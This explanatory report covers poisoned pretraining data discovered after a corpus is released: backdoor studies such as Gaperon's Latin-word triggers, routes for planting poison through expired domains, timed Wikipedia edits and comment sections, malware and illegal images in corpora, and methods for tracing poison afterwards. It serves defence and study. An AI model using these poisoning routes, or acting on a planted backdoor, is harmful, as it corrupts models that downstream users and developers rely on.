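# Poisoned data found in a pretraining corpus after release, and what can be done about it

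## What is poisoned pretraining data, and what changes when it is found after release?

Poisoned pretraining data is text, code or images that someone has planted in a pretraining corpus, the material from which a large AI model first learns, to change how the model behaves. These corpora often hold billions of documents, too many for any team to read, so developers release them and train models on them without knowing everything inside. Sometimes developers or outsiders recognise the poison only after release. The same happens with harmful content that nobody planted, such as malware or illegal images. By then, other people have copies of the corpus and models have learned from it, so deleting a bad file from the original does not remove it from the copies or change what the models learned.

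### From web crawl to model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines pretraining as the part of training in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. For text, most of that data comes from Common Crawl, an archive of regular web snapshots. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

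A crawler saves raw web pages, and an extraction program pulls out the plain text, discarding menus and other boilerplate. Dolma 3's rules then drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are the wrong length, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols. A language classifier keeps pages it rates as more than 65% likely to be English, and a quality classifier discards pages that score too low for their topic. Deduplication removes repeated documents. Apart from the blocklists, these steps measure whether a page reads like useful text, not whether it is true or safe.

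Code corpora are built in much the same way. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) built The Stack, a large public corpus of source code, from a list of 220.92 million repository names on the code-sharing site GitHub. They managed to download 137.36 million of the repositories, which held 51.76 billion files, only 5.28 billion of them distinct. They published the files whose licences allow free reuse, along with a smaller version with near-duplicates removed.

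Once a corpus is public, some people make derivative datasets by filtering, translating, relabelling or merging it. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) describes two training sets derived from the near-deduplicated version of The Stack's second edition, one covering more than 600 programming languages and the other 17. This kind of reuse is even more common with images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that people rarely download the billion-image corpora whole and mostly use them as a source for smaller subsets.

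A developer pretrains a base model, then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller body of data for a particular use. Other companies may fine-tune the result again or build it into their own software. A flaw in the base model can therefore reach a wide range of applications, as NIST points out, and the people who run them may never have seen the corpus.

### Three Latin words

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English language models whose developers deliberately poisoned the pretraining data so that others could study the effect. They chose two sequences of three Latin words. They put one sequence in 25,600 passages of ordinary English that then switched to French, and the other in another 25,600 passages that switched to German. Each passage appeared once in a training run of two to four trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

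Afterwards the developers tried the Latin words on 1,000 English documents that the models had not been trained on. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched to French in 99.3% of cases and to German in 99.0%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, switched in 91.2% and 89.6% of cases, respectively.

The doctored passages are the poison, and the Latin words are the trigger. The switch of language is the backdoor, a behaviour that the model learned from the poison and shows only when the trigger is present. The percentages are attack success rates, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a later study of the same models, used ten fake triggers per language, each the same length as the real one, to distinguish the response to the real trigger from the response to any odd Latin phrase.

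Language switching is convenient to study because it is harmless and immediately visible. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used an English-to-German switch for this reason, and found that the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs barely grows with model size. A backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers is harder to measure because it can only be tested after later training has taught the model to refuse such requests.

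Success rates from different studies are not always comparable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in models meant to work as command-line agents, sampled 32 answers to each prompt, and counted a success if any answer showed the behaviour. By that generous count, one backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of triggered prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. With a rarer string as the trigger, the rate was only 13.1% after the first round and 10.5% after the last. A backdoor can therefore survive later training almost unchanged, but its initial strength depends a good deal on its design.

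Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor in either case. The poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and they showed the backdoor behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt lacked the trigger.

### Where the harm lies

Besides backdoors, people find malicious code, illegal images and false claims in pretraining data after release. The harm may come from possessing the data, from running it, or from what a model learns from it.

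Planted poison like Gaperon's does harm through what a model learns from it. Owning an English paragraph that ends in French harms nobody. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but people are now openly trying. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that a project named Poison Fountain began in January 2026 to give website owners links to faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. Landymore thought it was too early to say how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could simply filter the material out.

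Malicious code does its damage mainly when someone runs it, so it is inert as text in a dataset. People usually write it to attack computers rather than models, so it counts as harmful content, not poison. A model can still learn from it. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a code-writing model trained on data from The Stack and warns that the model might be able to generate malware. Kocetkov and colleagues worried that such models would lower the skill an attacker needs to build ransomware.

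Possessing illegal images is already the harm, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. The main example is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports detecting hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in it. Holding a downloaded copy "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images", according to a study quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. According to the same study, the images probably also had some influence on what models produce.

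False claims, like backdoors, do harm through what a model learns, but they need no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) gives the example of "Pravda", a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded search results and web crawlers with pro-Kremlin material. Such text is poison if the publisher is aiming at models, but if the publisher is aiming at human readers and a crawler happens to pick it up, it is harmful content rather than poison. Whoever finds it in a corpus often can't tell which audience the publisher had in mind.

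A false answer does not prove that a model learned the claim in training. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), one group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on live web pages, so the claim may not have come from the training corpus. Graf and colleagues provide better evidence about training. They mixed short texts favouring one company over a rival into the pretraining data of small models, and the models came to assign higher probability to statements favouring that company.

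### Three dates and four things to repair

How much work poisoned data causes once it is found depends on three dates: collection, when the developer copies the content from its source; release, when other people can first obtain the corpus or a model that learned from it; and discovery, when someone recognises the content as harmful. If discovery comes before training and release, the developer deletes the files and has little else to do. Each month between release and discovery allows more downloads, derivative datasets and models.

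When poisoned data is found after release, four things may need repair: the publisher's master dataset, copies of it (including derivative datasets), models trained on it, and anything built from those models. Thiel divided the recommendations on LAION-5B similarly, with separate advice for people who keep copies of the dataset, people who alter existing models, and people who host those models.

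The early history of The Stack shows how much a correction to the master dataset affects. BigCode, the open research collaboration that created the corpus, did not fully scan it for malware before releasing it.

| Date | Event | Effect on the flagged files |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2022 | BigCode downloads the repositories | They enter the collection |
| Late 2022 | BigCode releases version 1.0 | Users can download them |
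| By January 2023 | BigCode trains the model SantaCoder on version 1.1 | They are still in the master dataset |
| Between February and May 2023 | BigCode releases version 1.2 without 654 files that a scanner had flagged as unsafe | They leave the master dataset; earlier downloads and SantaCoder stay as they were |

The fix in the last row repaired only the master dataset. BigCode depended on people who held copies to delete the data from them. Under the terms of use in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, anyone who downloads the corpus agrees to move to the newest usable version, and the maintainers promise an email when that version changes.

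No such notice could undo SantaCoder's training. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the model was trained on Python, Java and JavaScript files from version 1.1 after several rounds of filtering. The filtering may have removed some of the 654 files by chance, but any that remained had already affected the model's parameters. Releasing a new version of the dataset does not change the parameters of SantaCoder or of any model fine-tuned from it.

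Even the master dataset was only partly repaired. The version history on the project's page, BigCode's *The Stack*, describes the files left out of version 1.2 as "initially flagged malicious files (not exhaustive)". In July 2023 a user asked for the deletion of another file that was flagged as unsafe (willyninja30, 2023, *Delete data/java/train-00105-of-00285.parquet*). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode ran a proper malware scan for the second edition and removed 59,442 of 654 million files. The second edition is a different and larger collection, so this figure doesn't show how many files version 1.2 missed, but it does suggest that the earlier count of 654 was low. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* says the newest edition, at 113.7 terabytes, still comes with a warning that it may include malicious code.

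The most urgent repair depends on the content. Illegal images are a problem for anyone who holds them from the moment of download, even if no model is ever trained on them. A backdoor is mainly a problem in the trained models, so destroying every copy of Gaperon's Latin passages would not stop the released models from switching to French.

### Corpora that contain only links

The Stack is distributed with its content included, so everyone who downloads version 1.1 gets the same files. Many image corpora, such as LAION-5B, are instead lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images from those addresses themselves, so they may not all get the same files. Publishers choose this form because the images would take up hundreds of terabytes, or because of copyright and privacy.

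The publisher of a corpus of links looks at each image once, but every user downloads it again later, when the address may lead to something else. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, had changed between its release in November 2021 and August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the affected websites, including the 700 where the most images had changed, and found nothing malicious. But website names expire and anyone may then buy them, so a stranger can poison such a corpus after its release without changing the published list.

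The drift also complicates repair. If a website takes down an illegal image, later downloads will lack it, but earlier copies will still contain it. Removing the image's address from the publisher's list doesn't delete those copies either. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that open datasets are hard to clean, or to stop from spreading, when no central authority hosts the actual data.

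A corpus that includes its content avoids the drift, but it preserves whatever was there on the day of collection. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the official snapshot copies a page before they do, the vandalised text stays in that snapshot permanently.

Publishers of link lists can guard against later changes by including a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The user's download program computes the hash of the file it receives and rejects the file if the two hashes differ. This check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture, and it can't detect content that was already bad when the publisher computed the hash.

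## Why do checks before release miss harmful content?

Before releasing a corpus, developers run two main kinds of checks: filters that drop badly written pages and, in some cases, scanners that compare files with lists of known malware or illegal images. Harmful content passes the filters if it is well written, and it passes the scanners if nobody has listed it yet. If the corpus is a list of links, the content can also change after both checks.

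### Expired websites and timed edits

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data, and examined the damage that would follow. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get anything into a web-scale dataset. They described two ways to do it, both of which exploit the delay between one person checking the content and another copying it.

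An attacker can poison a corpus of image links by buying domain names that their owners have let lapse. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. A check on the day of release would not have prevented this. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired during that time. On release day, 0.1% of its image links already pointed to expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

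To see whether anyone had done this, Carlini and colleagues also looked for websites whose owner and images had both changed since the corpus came out. In an older corpus of 3.3 million images, they found one such website, and its new owner was only serving advertisements.

The other way is to vandalise Wikipedia just before its official snapshot. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article. By a conservative estimate from past editing records, an attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates leave out Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, which would stop most attempts on that scale.

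Both problems have partial remedies. The maintainers of six image datasets now publish hashes, but users who discard images that don't match them lose much of the data. Of the 3.3 million images in the older corpus, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Volunteers undo 90% of vandalism within a day, so the other 10% would still be in the snapshot.

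### Following a comment into a corpus

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and nearly all the rest come from ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger adds to such a site would reach a training corpus. They studied comment sections, where visitors can add text to pages they don't own, and divided the path from comment to corpus into three steps.

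First, researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for signs of a comment section and found them on 3.4%. Second, they took saved copies of those pages, replaced the real comments with planted ones of about 37 words, and ran the program that extracts plain text for Dolma 3. The planted comment was still in the text in 71.9% of cases. Third, they applied Dolma 3's filters. The rules on length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, the language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages.

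The chance that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

An attacker who tried every page in the crawl would succeed on about one page in 750, which is twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus.

Dolma 3's filters score each page as a whole, so a malicious comment can get into the corpus if the article it appears under is well written. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback. The revised comments did not survive significantly more often, probably because most of each page's score came from text the attacker had not written.

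The 0.13% figure is best read as an upper limit for this one route, because not every page with a comment section accepts comments from anyone. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without creating an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Spam protection that doesn't show in a saved page would lower it further. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and they tested only one developer's filters, so another corpus could give a higher or lower figure.

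A low inclusion rate offers limited protection because a backdoor needs few documents. Earlier experiments found that 250 were enough. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages at a rate of 0.13%, or about 820,000 at 0.03%. Graf and colleagues consider both numbers within reach of automated commenting.

Online advertisements did not work as a way to poison the data, although they also put a stranger's words on someone else's page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside frames whose text the scraper could not read, and the few slots with readable text held nothing an advertiser had written.

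Given these results, developers could change their filters to strip out comments before scoring a page, or to score comments separately. They could also treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, or compare successive crawls of the same page to see what visitors have added.

Website owners taking part in Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, put faulty code on their own pages, so they don't need comment forms. The code still has to get through extraction and filtering, and when Landymore reported on the campaign, it was too early to tell how much would.

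### What rewriting removes

After filtering, some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose and train on the result. They do this to improve the text, but paraphrasing also removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, using at least 250 pages for each kind. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, rewrite the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

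| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the preceding text | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger with an answer to a harmful request | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

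Rewriting removed almost everything that looked artificial and kept most of what read like normal prose. For example, the harmful answers mostly survived but lost the trigger meant to activate them. A model trained on the rewritten pages would be less likely to learn the backdoor, but its training data would still include the harmful answers.

This makes paraphrasing a useful defence against odd triggers, even though nobody designed it as one. It does much less against planted opinions and false claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A trigger made of ordinary English words might survive more often than the strings in this test. Developers who train on the original pages as well as the paraphrases lose part of the benefit, because the originals still contain the trigger.

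### A malware scan has a date

None of these filters checks for malware, so developers of code corpora also use antivirus scanners, which compare files against a long list of signatures. A signature is a rule that matches a known malicious file or a characteristic piece of one. Someone has to find and examine the malware before anyone can write the rule. The signature lag is the time between a malicious file's first appearance and the first rule that recognises it. During that time, a scan gives the same result for the malicious file as for a clean one. Hash lists of illegal images have the same limitation, since they contain only images that someone has already reported.

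Before releasing The Stack, BigCode removed only a handful of repositories that set off a security tool during the download. It removed 654 files after the release, when a scanner on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the corpus, found them.

A hosting site's scanner is a weak substitute for a scan of the source files. BigCode packs many source files into each of the large files that users download. The Java file that a user complained about in July 2023 was one of 285 such containers. If a scanner can't unpack a container, it can't compare the contents with its signatures. A host that scans a file only when someone uploads a new version will also keep the old result, no matter how many signatures are added later. And if the scanner's maintainers retire old signatures to keep the list manageable, a new scan may pass a file that an earlier one would have caught.

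BigCode improved its checks for the second edition. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode used the open-source scanner ClamAV with extra signatures from an outside publisher, SaneSecurity, dated 16 November 2023. It removed 59,442 files as a result, or 0.009% of the collection.

The scan covered source code, notebooks and discussions on GitHub, but not software documentation, questions and answers from Stack Overflow, scientific papers, Wikipedia or several collections of mathematics and programming problems. The unscanned sources supplied about 68 billion of the 913 billion tokens in the largest model's training set. Most of that text is probably harmless, but documentation and Stack Overflow answers contain a lot of code.

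The source code came from an archive snapshot of 6 September 2023. Malware uploaded the day before the snapshot therefore had 71 days to be found, examined and added to the list.

### How long malicious code goes unnoticed

Public package registries give some idea of whether 71 days is long enough. A package is software that programmers download and build into their own. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) covers 174 malicious packages that attackers published between 2015 and 2019, mostly for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. On average, a package was available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it. The median was 67 days and the longest was 1,216.

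If these lags applied to The Stack v2, nearly half of the malware uploaded just before the snapshot would still have been unknown when BigCode's signatures came out. This estimate is rough because Ohm and colleagues measured the time to a public report, and a scanner rule may come later or occasionally earlier. The packages are also old, and registries may now catch malware faster. On the other hand, the sample contains only packages that somebody eventually caught. A malicious script in a repository that nobody uses could also easily go unnoticed for longer than one in a popular package, which may have thousands of users who might notice something wrong.

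One case shows how much discovery can depend on luck. In December 2018 someone published a Python package with a name similar to a popular one's. The package downloaded a script to steal login keys from Windows computers, and it went undetected for nearly a year. In late November 2019 a second package appeared that contained no malicious code itself but depended on the first. Two weeks later someone reported both, and the registry deleted them. A scan of the first package in the summer of 2019 would probably have found nothing.

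A simple calculation shows what such lags mean for a corpus. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that malicious files arrive at a steady rate over the 24 months before a scan, and that the signature lag follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 7 months, close to the average that Ohm and colleagues found. A file that is *a* months old on the day of the scan is then still unrecognised with probability e^(−a/7). Averaging over all ages from 0 to 24 months gives

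(7/24) × (1 − e^(−24/7)) ≈ 0.28.

So the scan misses about 28% of the malicious files overall. It misses about 93% of those from the final month but only 3 or 4% of those from the first month.

The result depends very little on the exponential shape. For any distribution, the share that the scan misses can't exceed the mean lag divided by the collection period, which here is 7/24, or 29%. The median lag is a poor substitute for the mean, because a minority of very slow discoveries accounts for much of the total lag. Using the median of 67 days would give only 9%.

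A longer collection period lowers the share of malicious files that go unrecognised, but not their number. If the files were collected over ten years instead of two, the same lag would leave about 6% unrecognised. At the same rate of arrival, that is still about seven months' worth of malware. The Stack v2 contains many years of code, so the percentage of missed files could be low even if their number is sizeable.

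Scanning the same files again later would catch more of the harmful ones. In the example, a second scan after a year would leave about 5% unrecognised. The improvement would probably be slower in practice, because the lags in the package data are more uneven than an exponential distribution, with many quick discoveries and a long tail. The files still unrecognised after a first scan would come mostly from that tail. A second scan would also come too late to keep those files out of models already trained on the corpus.

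Some malicious files would pass even an up-to-date scan. About half of the packages in the collection disguised their code, for instance by encoding it, so a signature written for one version might not match another. About a third downloaded the harmful part only when they ran, so a corpus that includes such a file contains the instruction to fetch the malware but not the malware itself. However, 157 of the 174 packages belonged to groups that shared code or depended on one another, so one well-chosen signature can sometimes catch a whole group.

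### False alarms

Scanners also flag harmless files, and in a collection of this size even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. If BigCode's signatures had wrongly flagged just one file in 11,000, they would have produced about 59,000 false alarms, roughly as many as the total number of files the scan flagged. The 59,442 flagged files only matched a signature, and an unknown number of them will have been harmless.

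Lozhkov and colleagues list the most frequent matches in the code before filtering, and the list gives some reason to doubt that every match is malicious code. Two of the top ten signatures are spam rules, with 2,389 matches between them. The names of five others suggest that they detect suspicious features of JavaScript code rather than one known program. Plain text files had the most matches, 13,281, ahead of both HTML and JavaScript. Some of these may be malicious scripts saved under another name. Others may be articles or notes that quote malicious code, which would match because the quotation contains the same characters as the original.

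False alarms are probably more common in general web text, since it includes security blogs, archived spam and forum threads in which people ask what a strange script does. An alarm on a text corpus is therefore weaker evidence of harmful content than an alarm on a program. Someone has to open the file to check, and hardly anyone will do that for tens of thousands of matches.

To limit false alarms, BigCode left out the signatures that SaneSecurity rates as most likely to cause them. That is sensible on a personal computer, where a false alarm can delete a file the owner needs. It is less sensible for a training corpus, because BigCode could have removed twice as many files and still lost less than 0.02% of the collection. However, the lost files would mainly be security tutorials and research code, which a model needs to help people defend their systems.

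### Flaws disclosed after the snapshot

Code can also turn out to be harmful without anyone intending it. Programmers make mistakes that leave software open to attack, and a public catalogue called CVE lists the known flaws. New entries appear all the time, so a file can be acceptable on the day of a snapshot and, though unchanged, have a catalogued vulnerability a month later.

*Cracks in The Stack* measures how much of the code in The Stack v2 was later fixed elsewhere. It compares the fingerprints of 583 million file versions in the corpus with World of Code, an archive that records the history of nearly all public software projects. It counts a version as faulty if any project later changed the same file and the programmer's note on the change described a fix. 17% of the file versions had a newer version, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes, so about 3% of the corpus, or some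 17 million file versions, counted as faulty. Even the cleaned and deduplicated edition contained code with 6,947 catalogued flaws.

BigCode took only the latest version of each repository, but a lot of outdated code still got in, probably because programmers copy files from one project to another. When the original project fixes a mistake, the copies stay as they were. A corrected file may differ from a faulty one by a single line, so deduplication can treat them as near-identical and keep the faulty one. When BigCode found several near-identical files, it kept the one from the most popular repository and used the date of the last change only to break ties, a rule that does not favour the corrected file unless the repositories are equally popular.

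The 3% is a rough figure because it depends on the words that programmers used in their notes. It will include some trivial changes and miss fixes that nobody described as fixes. Another 58% of the files had never changed since their creation. *Cracks in The Stack* takes this as a sign that few people use them, in which case few people have looked for mistakes in them.

Known flaws are easier to deal with than malware in one respect, because a fix comes with a replacement. A developer who repeats the comparison before each training run can swap the faulty file for the corrected one without losing data. But the comparison can only find flaws that someone has already fixed, so it also has a lag.

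### Why a backdoor has no signature to wait for

Ohm and colleagues point out that malicious code and faulty code can look identical, because the difference is the programmer's intent. The problem is greater with poisoned text, which may contain no fault at all.

People usually discover malware because it does something noticeable, such as stealing passwords or locking files. A victim or a researcher keeps a sample, and someone writes a signature from it. Backdoor poison does nothing to the computers that store it, so a person who downloaded Gaperon's poisoned passages would have nothing to report. A user who hit on the trigger by chance would see the model behave strangely, but wouldn't learn which documents had taught it to.

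Developers who suspected that a corpus was poisoned would still have trouble writing a rule to find the poisoned passages. The Gaperon passages share only the three Latin words and a switch from English to French or German, so a hash of one passage would not match another. A simple text search finds every passage, but only for someone who knows the three words. Anyone else would have to search for the switch in language, which is also common in harmless web pages such as bilingual notices and language lessons.

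False claims are a little easier to trace when they come from a few publishers. Developers can block the addresses of a network such as Pravda once researchers have identified it, so a blocklist has a lag similar to that of a signature list. Blocklists don't help against claims scattered through the comment sections of thousands of ordinary websites, because blocking those sites would remove far more good text than bad.

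Malware therefore becomes easier to detect over time. In the example above, waiting a year and scanning again reduced the unrecognised share from 28% to 5%. The same wait would not help a developer find a backdoor unless, in the meantime, someone revealed the trigger, noticed the behaviour in a model or came across one of the poisoned documents by chance.

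## Once some bad documents are known, how are the rest found?

An investigation can start from a bad document, such as a poisoned page found by chance, or from a bad output, such as a model suddenly answering in French. Developers who have a document search the corpus for exact copies, altered copies, material from the same source and text with a similar meaning. If they have only an output, they look for the training text that caused it. Each poisoned document they find can lead to others, so they repeat these steps until they find nothing new. They aim to raise the identified fraction, which is the share of all poisoned items in the corpus that they have found.

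### Exact copies

The quickest search uses hashes. The developer computes the hash of the bad file and looks it up in a list of hashes for the whole corpus. Nobody has to open the files, which made the method suitable for the illegal images in LAION-5B. But this search misses any copy that has been altered, even by a single character.

A string search finds documents that share a phrase, such as the Latin trigger in Gaperon's passages, even if the rest of their text differs. Reading terabytes of text for each phrase would take too long, so developers build an index first. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search.

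Infini-gram, a search engine that uses such an index, needs about six times as much storage as the text itself. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that is only 44% of the size of the corpus. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine, and estimated that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting how often a short phrase occurs takes at most 0.4 seconds, and a phrase of about 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds.

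Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a word index, which lists the documents containing each word. It covers 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. The German part, 634 gigabytes, took about eight hours to index and another six to merge. Phrase searches averaged less than 0.2 seconds in every language. Searches that allow for misspellings were slower, averaging 3.5 seconds in German.

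Developers can't use a string search to find poisoned documents if they don't know the trigger, and rewriting can remove even a known trigger. The paraphrasing that Graf and colleagues tested deleted most triggers but kept most of the harmful answers, so a search for the trigger would miss nearly all the pages that still contained those answers.

### Altered copies

To find near-duplicates, developers usually cut each document into overlapping runs of a few words and measure how many runs two documents share:

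similarity = runs in both documents / runs in either document

A 100-word text contains 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of the 101 different runs they contain between them, a similarity of 0.90. Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus is impractical, so the software reduces each document to a short list of hashes and compares only documents whose lists partly match.

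Searching for near-duplicates of a known bad document is of limited use after training, because developers already run this kind of search when they deduplicate a corpus. Deduplication will have removed most near-identical copies of a poisoned page. An attacker who wants 250 documents to survive it has to make them differ, so the remaining poison is the kind this search is worst at finding.

Searching for fragments finds inexact copies. Xu and colleagues used their index to check whether test questions had leaked into training data. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted how many occurred in the corpus. An investigator could search for pieces of a poisoned page in the same way to find other pages that quote parts of it.

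Renaming the variables in code is enough to defeat a search for long matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested an exact-matching tool on code with changed names. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 percentage points on a score of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many unrelated files also contained.

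### Shared source and shared meaning

Two poisoned documents may share no wording but come from the same website, code account or week. Ohm and colleagues found that malicious software often comes in groups, so a developer who finds one bad file should list everything else from the same account and look for accounts that published similar files around the same time. Both of the indexes above store each document's source, which makes this search possible.

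Like a blocklist, a search by source fails against poison scattered through the comment sections of other people's websites.

To search by meaning, the developer uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the search can find paraphrases and even translations of a false claim. This method is of little use against poison like Gaperon's because the poisoned passages cover all kinds of subjects.

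A search for a false claim can also return documents that discuss the subject without making the claim. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of an English corpus for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". Of the five best matches, one asserted the claim, three were about court cases, and one asked the question and answered no. They say their index can search by meaning, but the query types they describe all match words. Embeddings might not have done better, since a claim and its denial often have similar embeddings. Someone still has to read the results to see which documents make the claim.

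### From an output to matching text

If the only evidence is something a model wrote, the developer can look for the same words in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data used for fine-tuning.

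OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the rarest stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of about 460 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

OLMoTrace's limit of ten documents is enough for a curious user, but an investigation needs every match. The system also looks up the model's answer, not the user's prompt, where a trigger would be. If a trigger made a backdoored model switch to French, OLMoTrace would probably return ordinary French web pages. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not prove the document caused the answer. A common false claim may appear on thousands of pages, and the model could have learned it from any of them.

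### Influence functions

Influence functions try to measure cause directly. They estimate how much a particular output would change if one training item had counted slightly less in training. The exact effect of leaving an item out can be found only by training the model again without it, which nobody can do for every item in a corpus. The estimate needs only the finished model and the data:

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

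Here *z* is a training item and *q* is the bad output. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a text low probability. ∇L is the gradient, which lists how much the loss changes when each parameter rises slightly on its own. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others.

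Without H, the formula only multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient for the bad output is (2, 1). A training item with gradient (3, 0) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6, so training on it made the bad output more likely. An item with gradient (−1, 2) scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so training on it made no difference to that output.

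The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually stop earlier. The formula also handles only one item at a time, which is a serious weakness in a search for poison. If 250 documents contribute to the same backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

### How Δ-Influence finds poison

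*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary influence scores often failed to pick out poisoned images. Its method starts from one image that the model misclassified because of a trigger, and computes the influence of every training image on that result. It then gives the image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the scores again to see how they change.

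The altered image no longer connects the trigger to the wrong answer, so the scores of the poisoned training images drop sharply. The scores of clean images move in no consistent direction. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags a training image only if its score drops sharply under nearly all of them.

The main tests used ResNet18, a small image classifier, and two standard sets of 50,000 tiny images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues planted between 125 and 500 poisoned images in each test, using three kinds of attack.

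| Attack | CIFAR-10: share of poison found | CIFAR-10: share of flagged images that were poison | CIFAR-100: share of poison found | CIFAR-100: share of flagged images that were poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image, wrong label | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Faint changes, correct label | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| Small patch in a corner, wrong label | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

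Removing the flagged images and retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. The best rival methods did so in three. But most of the flagged images were clean. To catch all 500 images with the faint pattern in CIFAR-10, the method flagged about 3,760, or 7.5% of the training set. The classifier was nearly as accurate without them, but a developer who wanted to know which images an attacker had planted would still have to sort through the list.

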